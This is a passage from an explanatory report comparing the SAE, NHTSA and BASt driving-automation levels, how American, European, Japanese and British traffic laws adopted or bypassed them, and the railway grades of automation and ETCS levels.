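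The report's rationale does not score the three scales on each criterion, so readers can't see how close the result was. The comparison was also not independent, because a B. Wendling and an A. Christensen co-wrote the report. They are evidently the later chair of the SAE committee and the man who drew the committee's graphics. Still, the definitions support part of the conclusion. NHTSA's levels do worse on the roles of driver and system because they put stability control in the same class as adaptive cruise control, although only adaptive cruise control takes over part of the driving.

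The project also filled a gap in J3016, whose first edition had described the lower levels only briefly. Tellis and colleagues split "monitoring" more finely by defining object and event detection and response, which means noticing and reacting to anything relevant on the road. A parking feature that steers into a space while the driver works the pedals is at level 1. If it also works the pedals, it reaches level 2 and no higher, because the driver must still stop the car if the sensors miss a child or a bollard.

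They also used the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as road type, speed, weather and time of day. Later editions of J3016 use both terms, with "operational design domain" replacing "driving mode", which the committee came to regard as imprecise. SAE International credits lessons from the CAMP project and from AdaptIVe, a European project. Some of the same people probably worked on both J3016 and the CAMP report, so each may have influenced the other.

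### The agency changes its mind

In early 2016 NHTSA was still using its own scale. An update to its 2013 statement (NHTSA, 2016) described fully autonomous vehicles as those at level 4 on that scale and promised guidance for manufacturers within six months. The CAMP report is dated March. NHTSA published the guidance in September as the *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016), which adopted SAE's definitions.

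NHTSA explained the change in a short note, which said that several definitions were in circulation and that there was a "need for standardization to aid clarity and consistency". In the note, the agency did not argue that SAE's levels were technically better or criticize the 2013 ones. It seems to have cared more about having one scale than about which scale it was, although a note this short may leave out some of the agency's reasons.

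The policy made level 3 the main dividing line. It called vehicles at levels 3 to 5, whose systems monitor the road, "highly automated vehicles" and addressed most of its guidance to them. Manufacturers were to classify their own systems, but NHTSA kept the right to disagree.

That right had little force, because the guidance was voluntary and the agency did not intend states to turn it into legal requirements. NHTSA planned to ask makers for a safety assessment letter on 15 subjects, from cybersecurity to ethical considerations, at least four months before they began testing a new feature on public roads. The letter was also voluntary, though NHTSA said it might make it compulsory later. A maker that picked the wrong level risked a letter from the agency but no fine. NHTSA could still order the recall of a dangerous car under its ordinary powers, but it had to show a safety defect, and the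 car's level would not determine whether it had one.

Self-classification also has a precedent in the CAMP report, which proposed that developers should identify the level of their own products. NHTSA might well have adopted this approach without the report, because American carmakers already certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards.

### J3016 after 2016

SAE published the second edition on 30 September 2016, the same month as the federal policy. This edition upgraded the document from an information report to a recommended practice and extended its coverage to the full range of levels. The June 2018 edition added terms, corrected a few errors and clarified points that readers often misunderstood. Every edition has had six levels, numbered 0 to 5.

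The April 2021 revision was the first that SAE wrote with ISO. The two bodies had formed a joint working group in 2018, which SAE International reported had members from nine countries. Wendling believed that ISO wanted the industry to use one set of terms in regulations and standards. The group removed much of the North American jargon, and ISO published a technically equivalent text in August 2021 as PAS 22736.

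One of the hardest problems in the 2021 revision was how to classify driverless cars that staff help from a distance. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and the car has to cross a double yellow line to get past. Wendling explained that the car is at level 3 if a worker in the control room takes over with a joystick, which counts as remote driving, and at level 4 if the worker only sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself. Earlier editions had allowed vehicles built only for driverless operation only at levels 4 and 5, so the 2021 text created a new class of such vehicles at level 3. This is one reason it matters which edition a law refers to.

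The committee also rejected the label "level 2-plus", which some suppliers had begun to use for advanced driver support. Wendling thought that the person in the driver's seat either has to supervise the system or does not.

ISO and SAE International began work on a successor on 8 August 2023. It has reached the committee draft stage, and the 2021 edition remains current.

Through all these revisions, SAE has presented the levels as a description. The 2014 summary calls them "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal". The 2021 edition states that it imposes no requirements, and that nobody should call a feature unsafe or non-compliant merely because it does not meet the definition of level 4. The numbers are not meant to rank quality, although most people probably read them that way. No set of tests can establish a feature's level. A prototype that its maker intends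 for level 4 stays at level 4 even while a test driver sits behind the wheel ready to intervene. Wendling called the scheme a convention that "could be other than it is".

The SAE levels remain popular despite criticism. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) attacked them as a liability for design and regulation, but *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) reviewed the alternatives and found none as widely accepted. The German Federal Government now uses SAE's levels instead of BASt's to explain automated driving to the public. *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from the American education campaign PAVE, still describes the SAE levels as the industry's standard language.

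### What the dates rule out

SAE's levels prevailed although they were published last. BASt had its categories in 2010 and published its report in 2012, and NHTSA followed in 2013. Early backing may still explain the outcome, because the main carmakers' associations supported SAE's levels within about six months, and neither older scale seems to have had comparable support. Part of BASt's scheme also lasted, since SAE's levels share its division by who handles the fallback, which NHTSA's levels lacked. Tellis and colleagues labelled their own table of levels "SAE/BASt".

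The dates count most strongly against legal authority as the explanation. The three industry endorsements came between 26 and 33 months before NHTSA's policy, so the policy cannot have caused them. The associations might have expected NHTSA to adopt SAE's levels eventually, but this is hard to believe of VDA, which endorsed them only seven months after NHTSA published its own scale. The levels of SAE, a private society, also replaced two government schemes. The dates are consistent with federal backing later spreading SAE's levels further, for instance to state legislators who had no reason to follow an engineering committee.

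Access to rule-makers fits the record better. Government experts sat on the SAE committee, NHTSA paid for the carmakers' comparison, and the agency switched about six months after the date of that report. But access can't be the whole explanation, because the scale NHTSA dropped was its own. The agency may have followed the CAMP report's advice, or it may have seen that the industry had already settled on J3016 and used the report as support. The public documents don't show which.

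Fit to the legal question is harder to judge, because the 2016 policy created no duty for the levels to fit. A legal purpose does not seem to have been enough, since lawyers and engineers designed BASt's categories together for questions of liability, and those categories did not do best. SAE's levels were more useful to regulators who care about where a system works. The policy asked makers to define the operating conditions of every system, and NHTSA's old level 4 did not allow for such limits. That may have been a practical reason for the switch, though the agency did not mention it.

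SAE's levels are no easier to verify than NHTSA's were. NHTSA's level 2 was partly defined by the driver's hands and feet being off the controls, which an inspector could at least see, whereas SAE's own text rules out a conclusive test for its levels. NHTSA dealt with this difficulty by leaving the classification to manufacturers, as the theory predicts for classes that are hard to check.

NHTSA could also replace its 2013 levels easily, with a one-page note, because they were part of a preliminary policy statement and no federal permit or penalty depended on them. If it had already been licensing cars by its own level 4, it would first have had to decide what to do about every licence holder whose car SAE's definitions classified differently.

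## What traffic laws took from the levels, and what they left out

Legislators who wanted to license self-driving cars, or to settle who pays after a crash, had to put a definition into binding law, which NHTSA did not have to do with its 2013 levels. They could cite an edition of J3016 and its numbers, copy SAE's wording without the numbers, borrow another scheme's categories, or write their own test. American lawmakers have mostly cited J3016, copied its wording, or written their own tests. The main laws in Europe and Japan leave the numbers out.

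### The American states

Nevada acted first, in June 2011, before BASt, NHTSA or SAE had published a scale it could cite. Its legislature defined an autonomous vehicle as one that uses artificial intelligence, sensors and satellite positioning to drive itself without a person's active intervention. Adaptive cruise control combined with lane-keeping arguably met that definition on an easy stretch of road. In 2013 the legislature changed the test to whether the car could drive without a person's active control or monitoring, and excluded driver assistance. In 2017 it switched to J3016 and covered levels 3 to 5.

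California's 2012 statute also used its own test, which asked whether the technology could drive without a person's active physical control or monitoring. Arkansas put much the same words into a law in April 2017, according to NCHRP's *Legal Landscape*, a review for a national highway research programme. Arkansas could have cited J3016, which by then was in its second edition and had federal backing. The Arkansas law added "for any duration of time", which makes the class wide enough that it arguably includes a system that needs no monitoring for ten seconds.

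Other states cited the level numbers but drew the line in different places. *Understanding AV Regulation* (Hockstad and Fisher, 2021), a guide from a transport policy centre in Alabama, reports that Colorado's law covers only levels 4 and 5, while New Mexico's covers levels 3 to 5. A car with a level 3 motorway feature therefore legally becomes an autonomous vehicle when it crosses from Colorado into New Mexico. Connecticut's line is the same as Colorado's.

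Alabama's law copies SAE's wording but leaves out the level numbers. It covers commercial vehicles with hardware and software that can together perform "the entire dynamic driving task on a sustained basis", which is SAE's description of levels 3 to 5. Texas used the same phrase in 2017 but added that the system must need no human supervision and must handle its own failures, which raises the threshold to level 4 without mentioning a level. When a state copies the words into its law, a later edition of J3016 can't change that law, and readers don't need to buy or find another document.

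Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many states use each method. NCHRP found that 29 states and the District of Columbia had passed some legislation on automated vehicles by June 2018. Hockstad and Fisher, relying on the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, put the figure at 32 in mid-2021. Twenty of these, including the District of Columbia, allowed the public to use the vehicles, and 12 allowed only testing. Hockstad and Fisher add that many states don't refer to levels at all.

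### What the state definitions switch on

Most of the duties that Hockstad and Fisher describe depend on something other than a level, such as the type of vehicle or the absence of a driver. Alabama and Louisiana require $2 million of liability insurance for automated commercial vehicles, and Florida requires $1 million. Arizona requires a plan for dealing with the police before a car may run without a human driver. Utah exempts a car from its ban on unattended vehicles when an automated system or a remote driver is operating it.

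One reason is that traffic codes are built around the driver. NCHRP's *Developing the Autonomous Vehicle Action Plan* reports a front-to-back audit of 15 state codes that closely examined well over 5,000 provisions. Words such as "driver" and "operator" appeared hundreds and sometimes thousands of times in a single code, and the auditors listed unclear definitions of these terms first among their ten main concerns. They acknowledge that the audit was subjective, and they did not test whether different readers would flag the same provisions. Even so, the problem is clear in Arkansas, where "a driver who transports a child" is responsible for the child seat. If a remote operator is in charge of the car and a parent is in the back, a level number doesn't settle who has that duty.

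A federal ruling took the same approach. When Google asked whether software could be the "driver" under federal vehicle-safety standards, NHTSA answered that it could, based on what the system did in the car. The agency added that Google might still be unable to certify the car under standards written for human drivers.

Some laws grant permissions based on whether a system assists the driver or does the driving. Most states ban video screens that the driver can see. Virginia amended its ban to allow them while an automated driving system is engaged, and NCHRP describes the exemption as covering levels 3 to 5. The exemption makes sense because a person who doesn't have to watch the road while the system drives can safely watch a video.

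California's scheme uses both the SAE level number and a test of its own. The 2012 statute required the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write safety rules. The DMV adopted testing rules in 2014 and released draft rules for public use in December 2015. It revised the draft on 30 September 2016, ten days after the new federal policy, and defined an autonomous vehicle as one at SAE levels 3, 4 or 5. According to NCHRP, the department wanted its rules to match NHTSA's. Federal guidance therefore seems to have helped bring SAE's levels into state law, although the federal policy said states should not turn it into legal requirements.

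In that draft, a vehicle's level decided whether the scheme covered it. The kind of permit depended on whether the maker was testing the car or putting it into public use, and on whether a person sat in the driver's seat. Makers needed five million dollars in insurance or a bond, and test drivers had to be qualified and able to take over. Another clause made the maker responsible for obeying traffic law whenever a car that needed no driver was running within its intended conditions. It described that ability in words instead of using a level. The draft also barred makers from advertising lower-level cars as "self-driving", "automated" or "auto-pilot".

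### NHTSA's crash-reporting order

The clearest American case of a duty attached to a single level is NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01, issued in June 2021. It requires named makers and operators to report certain crashes or face civil penalties. The order covers vehicles with an automated driving system (levels 3 to 5) and vehicles with level 2 driver assistance. A company has to report if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA has amended the order three times.

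The two groups have different duties. The company must report a crash in which its car hits a cyclist, whether the system in use was at level 2 or level 4. If the crash only damages property, the company may have to report it for a car with an automated driving system but not for one at level 2. A car with only adaptive cruise control is at level 1, and its maker has no duty under the order.

The order therefore gives legal effect to two of SAE's boundaries, between levels 1 and 2 and between levels 2 and 3. It relies on the maker to say which side of the second boundary a feature is on. A maker that describes a feature as level 2 has fewer crashes to report but is still covered by the order, whereas it can avoid a state permit scheme that begins at level 3.

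### Congress

Congress has tried since 2017 to write the levels into law. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act that September, and a Senate bill, the AV START Act, followed. Both applied to levels 3 to 5 and would have let a manufacturer seek exemptions from federal safety standards for up to 100,000 vehicles, compared with 2,500 under the existing rules. Neither became law.

Members of the House introduced a new SELF DRIVE Act in February 2026. According to Sidley's analysis of the draft, *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, it would be the first federal statute to incorporate SAE's levels, again 3 to 5. Makers would have to prepare a "safety case", a documented argument that the system is safe enough, and Smart Cities Dive reported that they could certify it themselves. A subcommittee advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 (Congress Docket, 2026). The bill's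 sponsor, Bob Latta, wants national standards that would override state limits, according to *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026).

Two other House bills use the level numbers in more detail. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), a rewrite of a general vehicle-safety bill, takes its definitions of levels 2 to 5 from the April 2021 edition of J3016. To count as a "partially automated driving system" under the bill, a system must do part of the driving while the driver is expected to monitor it, and it must also be level 2. The bill's definition of automated driving systems likewise combines a description with a requirement that the system be level 3, 4 or 5.

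The bill also handles new editions in an unusual way. Within 120 days of SAE revising one of these definitions, the Secretary of Transportation would have to ask for public comment and decide whether to adopt the change. If the Secretary refused, the old definition would stay in force. SAE could therefore start the process but could not change anyone's duties alone, and the Secretary could not let the reference go out of date without making a decision. SAE and ISO are working on a successor to the 2021 edition, so the clause could soon matter.

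*House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) summarises the rules for automated trucks and buses in the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year transport bill. The bill has its own definition of an automated driving system and takes other terms from J3016 and any later edition that the Secretary adopts. It would require a human fallback driver in the driver's seat of every level 3 truck. The level alone would trigger this duty, with good reason, because level 3 is by definition the class that needs a person as the fallback. The bill would also require a person on board any vehicle that carries hazardous materials or mainly children, whatever its level.

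A House committee approved the transport bill by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026. Davis (2026) wrote in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, for the campaign group Transportation for America, that the full House had not debated or voted on it by 6 November and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress in January. He wants Congress to drop the bill, but the Democrat likely to lead the committee in 2027 wants to use it as a starting point.

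NHTSA is moving away from classification. The agency plans to set "behavioral competencies" for autonomous vehicles, with tests to measure them, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, wants objective standards so that a maker can "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. SAE levels could not give makers that certainty, because no set of tests can establish a level. NHTSA hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. In June 2026 it also proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in driverless vehicles.

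### Germany, the European Union, the United Nations and Japan

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to cover cars with a "highly or fully automated driving function". The names match BASt's categories of high and full automation. They don't fit SAE's categories, because SAE's "high automation" (level 4) needs no driver as the fallback, while the German act requires the driver to stay ready to take over. The names therefore very probably come from BASt's scheme or the German debate that grew out of it.

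The act adopted BASt's category names but not the distinction between them. In BASt's scheme, only a fully automated car could be relied on to make itself safe without the driver, but the act requires the same features for both categories. The system must be able to drive after the driver switches it on, obey traffic rules, let the driver override it at any time, recognise when she has to take over, and warn her early enough.

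The driver of a car in this class may turn her attention away from the road, but she has to stay alert enough to take over without delay. If the function causes a crash, the limit on the vehicle keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries rises from five to ten million euros. The maker has to declare in the system description that the car meets the list, and the function must also satisfy international rules or hold a European approval. In 2021 Germany added a separate class for cars with an "autonomous driving function", which can drive without a person at the wheel in an approved operating area. These cars need a permit and a named person to supervise them remotely. This class has no level number either, and its name isn't one of BASt's.

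The European Union's General Safety Regulation of 2019 defines two classes of vehicle by how much driver supervision they need. An "automated vehicle" can move for certain periods without continuous supervision, but its driver is still expected to intervene. A "fully automated vehicle" needs no supervision. Only the first class must have a system that monitors whether the driver is available. In 2022 the European Commission issued detailed rules for approving fully automated vehicles, which describe an automated driving system in SAE's words but omit its level numbers.

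Many countries outside the United States also follow United Nations vehicle regulations. Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane for long periods without further input from the driver. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h. Regulation 171, adopted in 2024, covers assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible. These systems must check that the driver is paying attention. A maker that changes a feature from driving the car to assisting the driver must therefore meet a different set of requirements. In January 2026 the UN working party on automated vehicles approved draft general rules for automated driving systems, for adoption by the world forum that issues these regulations. The draft again uses SAE's phrase about performing the entire driving task, and would require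 makers to provide a safety case and monitor their systems after sale.

Since 2020, Japan's Road Traffic Act has recognised an "automatic operation device", which can replace the driver's perception, prediction, judgement and handling of the car under conditions that the transport minister sets. A driver who uses the device within those conditions may look at a phone or a screen if she can take over at once. An amendment in force since April 2023 lets operators run vehicles without a driver if they hold a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission. Officials and carmakers commonly describe the two stages as SAE levels 3 and 4, but the act doesn't use those terms.

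### Britain's self-driving test

The British law is the most deliberate departure from the levels. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, consulted three times and published a joint report in January 2022. They used J3016 to explain the technology but recommended their own legal test.

The Commissions' main reason was that the law needs a yes-or-no answer about whether the person in the driving seat is responsible for how the car drives. A six-level scale has five boundaries, and most of them make no difference to that question. The Commissions wanted a clear line between features that assist a driver and features that do the driving.

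Another reason was safety, since a level 3 car can still drive badly. The Commissions thought a public authority should decide whether a car drives well enough for people to stop watching it, and that the maker's description was not enough.

The Commissions also disagreed with part of level 3. Under J3016, the person who serves as the fallback should notice some obvious failures in the car, such as a burst tyre, even without a prompt. The Commissions thought it unfair to tell a person she may stop watching and then blame her for missing something, so under their scheme she has to respond only to a clear demand to take over. A level 3 feature could pass or fail their test, depending on how much it required of her.

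Parliament followed this approach in the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. A vehicle passes the self-driving test if its maker designed or adapted it so that a feature can drive it autonomously, and the feature can do so "safely and legally". A vehicle drives autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. The government must publish safety principles that aim for at least the safety of careful and competent human drivers. The transport secretary then decides whether to authorise the vehicle.

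Authorisation makes a company answerable for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat, whom the act calls the "user-in-charge", cannot be prosecuted for the car's driving while the feature is on, but she keeps other duties, such as insurance and children's seat belts. This settles the child-seat problem that Hockstad and Fisher found in American codes. The act also separates features that need a user-in-charge from those that don't, which roughly matches the line between levels 3 and 4. The government expects to bring the whole scheme into force in late 2027.

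The test keeps the maker's intention as a condition and adds performance as a second. This makes it harder to apply than a level, because a company can't know for certain that a regulator will judge its car safe, and the regulator needs staff and data to decide. The British choice counts against the theory that lawmakers prefer whichever class is easiest to check, though the act requires the difficult judgement before the car goes on sale, so that a court doesn't have to make it after a crash.

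### The level 2 loophole

A classification based purely on intent is open to abuse. Under J3016, a feature's level reflects the maker's design intent, so two cars with the same software on the same street can be at different levels. Suppose a company testing a driverless taxi puts an employee in the driver's seat to catch mistakes. The car is at level 4 throughout the trial because the company intends it to drive without one. In California, the company needs a testing permit, insurance and trained drivers. Another company sells similar software to the public, tells buyers to supervise it at all times and calls it level 2. It needs none of these, even though its untrained customers do the same work as the first company's trained staff.

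Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued this for years. In *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021), he called the problem the "Level 2 loophole" and accused the industry of gaming regulators by promoting J3016, which isn't a safety standard, as the basis for safety rules, and by using the level 2 label to put test platforms on public roads without oversight. He proposed ordinary regulation for features that resemble cruise control, and rules for test platforms based on J3018, a separate SAE document on how to run road tests safely.

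In a 2022 essay, Koopman concluded that no government should put the J3016 levels into its safety regulations, and he credited UN Regulation 157 with leaving them out. His case rests partly on how people behave. Drivers stop paying attention when a machine does most of the driving, and a better machine makes this worse because it gives them fewer reasons to look up. A person supervising a left turn also has to guess what the car will do, and she may have to brake after it has moved into the path of oncoming traffic. J3016 also doesn't require a feature to refuse to work outside the conditions it was designed for.

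Two years later, in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, Koopman (2024) proposed a compromise. Level 2 features that can also turn at a junction or take a slip road would get their own legal class, regulated like level 3. A feature that only follows one road, even if it changes lanes, would stay at level 2. He chose this test because it is simple and fairly unambiguous. An inspector could apply it by watching the car, regardless of what the maker intended. He still had a plan for replacing the levels altogether, but American bills already covered level 3 and above, so adding one class to those bills looked like the fastest fix.

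A drawback of the proposal is that it would put a feature that turns slowly at quiet junctions under stricter rules than a lane-keeping system at 130 km/h, even though Koopman himself points to deaths involving plain level 2 features. The SAE committee objects to "level 2-plus" because a person either has to supervise or doesn't. That is a fair point about classification, but it doesn't answer the safety argument, because a person can be required to supervise and be unable to do it.

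Tesla became the main test of the loophole. In late 2020 its lawyers told the California DMV that its city-driving feature was at level 2. The feature could not reliably recognise or respond to hazards such as road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones, they explained, so the driver had to do that part of the task. This is quite a strong reading of J3016, since level 2 is defined by the driver's responsibility for noticing and responding to events. But it means that a feature can avoid the rules for autonomous vehicles because it fails to detect or handle some hazards. Tesla weakened its position by also telling the public that it intended the software to drive without supervision. J3016 relies on design intent, but doesn't make clear whether that means the intent for the version on the road or for the finished product.

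The DMV accepted Tesla's classification at first. In January 2022 it told the company that it was reconsidering, after videos of dangerous driving and federal investigations. It did not go on to require a testing permit, but in July 2022 it accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". California's legislature passed a law the same year that forbids makers and dealers from marketing a "partial driving automation" feature in a way that suggests the car is autonomous. In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla's marketing was deceptive, and threatened to suspend its licence to sell cars for 30 days. It dropped the suspension in February 2026 because Tesla had changed its marketing. California had made Tesla market its level 2 feature more honestly, but the testing rules still did not apply to it.

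Federal regulators took a different position, that their powers over defects don't depend on the level. Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023 after NHTSA objected to how the software behaved at junctions, among other problems. That December it recalled about two million over weak checks on whether drivers were paying attention. The crash-reporting order also gave NHTSA information on level 2 crashes. Koopman complains that the order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, so nobody can use it to calculate a crash rate. Unlike a permit, a recall also comes only after the feature is on the road.

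The loophole is therefore largest where the law requires a permit above a certain level and almost nothing below it. Manufacturers gain less from the lower label in Europe, where assistance features need approval too.

### How often the number matters

The table sorts the enacted laws and rules described above by where their definitions come from. It covers the texts that best show the differences, so its proportions can't represent traffic law as a whole.

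| Legal text | Source of the definition | Main line |
|---|---|---|
| Nevada, 2011 | Own test | Assisting or driving |
| Nevada, since 2017 | Cited SAE levels | Level 3 and above |
| California statute, 2012 | Own test | Assisting or driving |
| California regulations | Cited SAE levels | Level 3 and above |
| New Mexico | Cited SAE levels | Level 3 and above |
| Colorado | Cited SAE levels | Level 4 and above |
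| Connecticut | Cited SAE levels | Level 4 and above |
| Alabama | SAE wording, no number | Assisting or driving |
| Texas, 2017 | SAE wording, no number | Whether it needs a person as fallback |
| Arkansas, 2017 | Own test | Assisting or driving |
| NHTSA's crash order | SAE levels | Level 2, and level 3 and above |
| Germany, 2017 | BASt's names | Assisting or driving |
| Germany, 2021 | Own test | Whether it needs a person at the wheel |
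| EU regulation, 2019 | Own test | Assisting or driving |
| EU approval rules, 2022 | SAE wording, no number | Whether it needs a person as fallback |
| UN Regulation 157 | Own test | Assisting or driving |
| Japan's Road Traffic Act | Own test | Assisting or driving |
| UK, 2024 | Own test | Assisting or driving |

Six of the 18 texts use SAE's numbers, and all six are American. Five of those use a number only as a minimum, so they put level 5 cars in the same class as level 4 cars, and usually level 3 cars too. Only NHTSA's order sets separate duties for a single numbered level, though California's marketing law does something similar with SAE's name for level 2. The fallback driver in the BUILD America 250 Act would be another case if Congress revives that bill.

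Thirteen of the 18 texts mainly distinguish assisting from driving, which is roughly the boundary between levels 2 and 3. The other five mainly distinguish vehicles that still need a person from those that don't. None of the 18 has a rule that depends on the boundary between levels 4 and 5, even though the public probably finds a level 5 car, which can go anywhere, easiest to picture. Legislators wanted to know whether somebody had to watch the road and whether somebody had to be there at all, and they could ask both questions without using the level numbers.

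## Rail: grades of automation and train-control levels

Railways have two numbered scales. Grades of Automation (GoA) classify train operation by the tasks staff still do, while the levels of the European Train Control System (ETCS), the EU's common signalling and train-protection system, classify lines by how information passes between track and train. A driverless metro can be at the top grade without any ETCS equipment, and a train on a line with the most advanced ETCS level can be driven entirely by hand. EU law uses both scales. One ETCS level determines what equipment a train must carry, which no SAE number does for a car in Europe.

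### Who does what on the train

*Automated metros*, a guide from the International Association of Public Transport (UITP), explains that the grades of automation divide the basic tasks of running a train between staff and the control system.

| Grade | Speed and braking | Doors and departure | Emergencies | Staff on board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | Driver, by sight | Driver | Driver | Driver |
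| GoA 1 | Driver; system brakes if she breaks a limit | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA 3 | System | Attendant or system | Attendant and control room | Attendant |
| GoA 4 | System | System | System and control room | None needed |

A tram in street traffic is at grade of automation (GoA) 0. At GoA 2 the train accelerates, brakes and stops at the right spot by itself, but the driver closes the doors, starts the train and watches the track ahead. From GoA 3 up, nobody sits at the front to watch, so the system has to keep the train from hitting people and obstacles, often with the help of fences and platform doors.

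A separate International Electrotechnical Commission safety standard, IEC 62267, covers driverless and unattended trains. Its contents list pairs hazardous situations with possible safeguards, starting with collisions on the track (IEC, 2009). The standard does not cover metros that stay at GoA 2, so operators can tell from the grade which safety standard to read.

The grades have no counterpart to SAE's level 3, which keeps a driver on standby. Japan has partly filled the gap with an unofficial "GoA 2.5". On JR Kyushu's Kashii Line, a staff member without a driver's licence has sat in the front cab since 2024, ready to stop the train in an emergency.

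### Where the grades came from

Automatic trains are older than the grades of automation. London's Victoria line opened with automatic driving in 1968, and Lille opened a driverless metro in 1983. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Future issues and challenges* reports that UITP then defined the grades and the IEC adopted them. They became part of IEC 62290-1, a standard for controlling urban trains. Its first edition also included a concept called "grade of line", which the next edition removed, according to the SIST (2014) summary.

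No other grading scale seems to have competed seriously with this one. American standards for automated metros and airport shuttles mostly specify functions and performance without ranking whole systems. Metro operators already had names for the upper grades, such as "driverless" and "unattended" train operation, but the IEC adopted these as labels for its own grades.

The standard, now in its third edition (IEC 2025), still covers only urban passenger lines. Main-line engineers borrowed its grades when they began to add automatic driving to ETCS. In 2018 London's Thameslink became the first railway to carry passengers this way, at GoA 2. The lower grades suit main lines well, since a driver closing the doors does much the same job on a commuter train as on a metro. The upper grades fit less well because main lines have level crossings, animals and long unfenced stretches.

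### How information reaches the train

The EU's rail agency, ERA, defines the ETCS levels for drivers in a handbook. At level 0 the train has ETCS equipment but the line has no working system to supervise it. The equipment only checks the train's speed against a maximum, and the driver follows lineside signals. At level NTC ("national train control"), the train runs under a country's existing system.

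At level 1 the train receives information only at certain points, from transponders between the rails. If a signal clears after the train has passed one transponder, the train can't receive the update until it reaches the next. The driver therefore still has to watch the signals, unless extra equipment sends updates between transponders.

At level 2, a control centre radios the train its movement authority, which is permission to run as far as a given point. Under the original definitions, equipment on the track still detected where trains were. At level 3, the train reported its own position and confirmed that no wagons had come loose, so railways could leave out most of the detection equipment and run trains closer together.

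A level applies to a stretch of line, and the driver's rules change when the train enters a stretch with a different level. On leaving a level 0 area, the driver has to acknowledge the change on the screen within five seconds, or the train brakes.

China built a similar system with five levels, numbered 0 to 4. Its level 3 uses radio much as ETCS level 2 does, so engineers can't safely assume that a level number means the same thing in both systems, just as they can't assume that "high automation" means the same thing on BASt's scale and SAE's.

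### How the ETCS levels became law

Each European railway had its own train-protection system, so a locomotive crossing a border needed equipment for both systems. An EU directive of 1996 called for technical specifications that would let high-speed trains run across the network. A group of railways worked on the ETCS specification, joined in 1998 by six signalling manufacturers, and the Commission made ETCS mandatory for high-speed lines in 2002. A later decision (European Commission, 2012) required it wherever an EU-funded project installed or upgraded train protection.

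The current rules are in a technical specification for control-command and signalling, which binds every member state directly. The European Commission issued the current version in 2023 and amended it through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/693* (2026). ETCS is the "Class A" system, and the old national systems are "Class B". In the previous version, the European Commission (2016) complained that Class B systems "significantly hamper" the movement of locomotives, but accepted that lines without ETCS needed them for safety.

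The regulation lets each railway choose which ETCS level to install, but the chosen level triggers legal duties. For example, a train needs data radio to run on a level 2 line, while that radio is generally optional on other lines. Officials can check a line's level by looking at its equipment.

The safety target, by contrast, is the same at every level. Random failures of the on-board equipment may cause a train to exceed its speed or distance limits no more than once in a billion operating hours. For a fleet of 1,000 trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, that is about once in 200 years. An accredited independent body has to check the maker's risk assessment, so a supplier can't show that it meets the target just by choosing a label.

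The definitions are in technical documents that the regulation's appendix makes mandatory. ERA's *Control Command and Signalling TSI* lists several generations of these documents, which may coexist on trains and track. Changing the specification requires a formal change request, as the European Commission explains. This arrangement resembles a fixed-edition reference, except that EU bodies manage both the cited documents and the law that cites them.

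Britain left this system but kept most of its content. Its first national rules after leaving the EU "substantially reproduced" the EU text, according to the UK government (2025), and the second edition mainly adopts the 2023 changes. British railways buy signalling from much the same suppliers as the rest of Europe.

### How far the law goes towards driverless trains

Metros are outside the EU's rail interoperability directive, so national rules apply. In France the prefect, who represents the state locally, approves a safety file that an independent assessor has examined. In Germany a technical supervisory authority oversees metros under the federal tramway regulation, and in Britain an operator needs safety certification from the rail regulator. In all three countries, the operator has to show that its own line is safe. Assessors use the grade mainly to see which of the driver's tasks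 the equipment has taken over.

The 2023 revision of the EU specification added automatic driving at GoA 1 and 2 for main lines. Malfait and Hernandez Fernandez (2024), in *ERTMS Specifications inside CCS TSI 2023/1695*, give extra capacity and lower energy use as the reasons. No line has to adopt automatic driving. Each member state decides through its national plan and must give railways at least five years' notice of new functions that trains will need.

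The 2026 amendment added testing procedures but still specifies functions only "up to Grade of Automation 2". The EU therefore has no common specification for driverless main-line trains. A railway that wanted to run them would have to persuade safety authorities with its own evidence.

Such a case succeeded in 2018, when Australia's rail safety regulator accredited the mining company Rio Tinto to run iron-ore trains without drivers in the Pilbara. The first loaded train ran that July. But Rio Tinto owns the track, carries no passengers there and operates in a nearly empty region, so the approval is a weak precedent for a busy passenger line.

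Europe's Rail (2025), the EU's rail research partnership, expects the next rule changes to follow agency recommendations in 2026 and 2028. The last two recommendations each took more than a year to become law. An EU specification for GoA 3 or 4 is therefore unlikely before 2027, and could easily come much later.

### What happened to level 3

The 2023 revision merged ETCS levels 2 and 3. The regulation now refers to "ETCS level 2 (formerly ETCS level 2 or level 3)" without explaining the change, though the engineering record suggests a reason.

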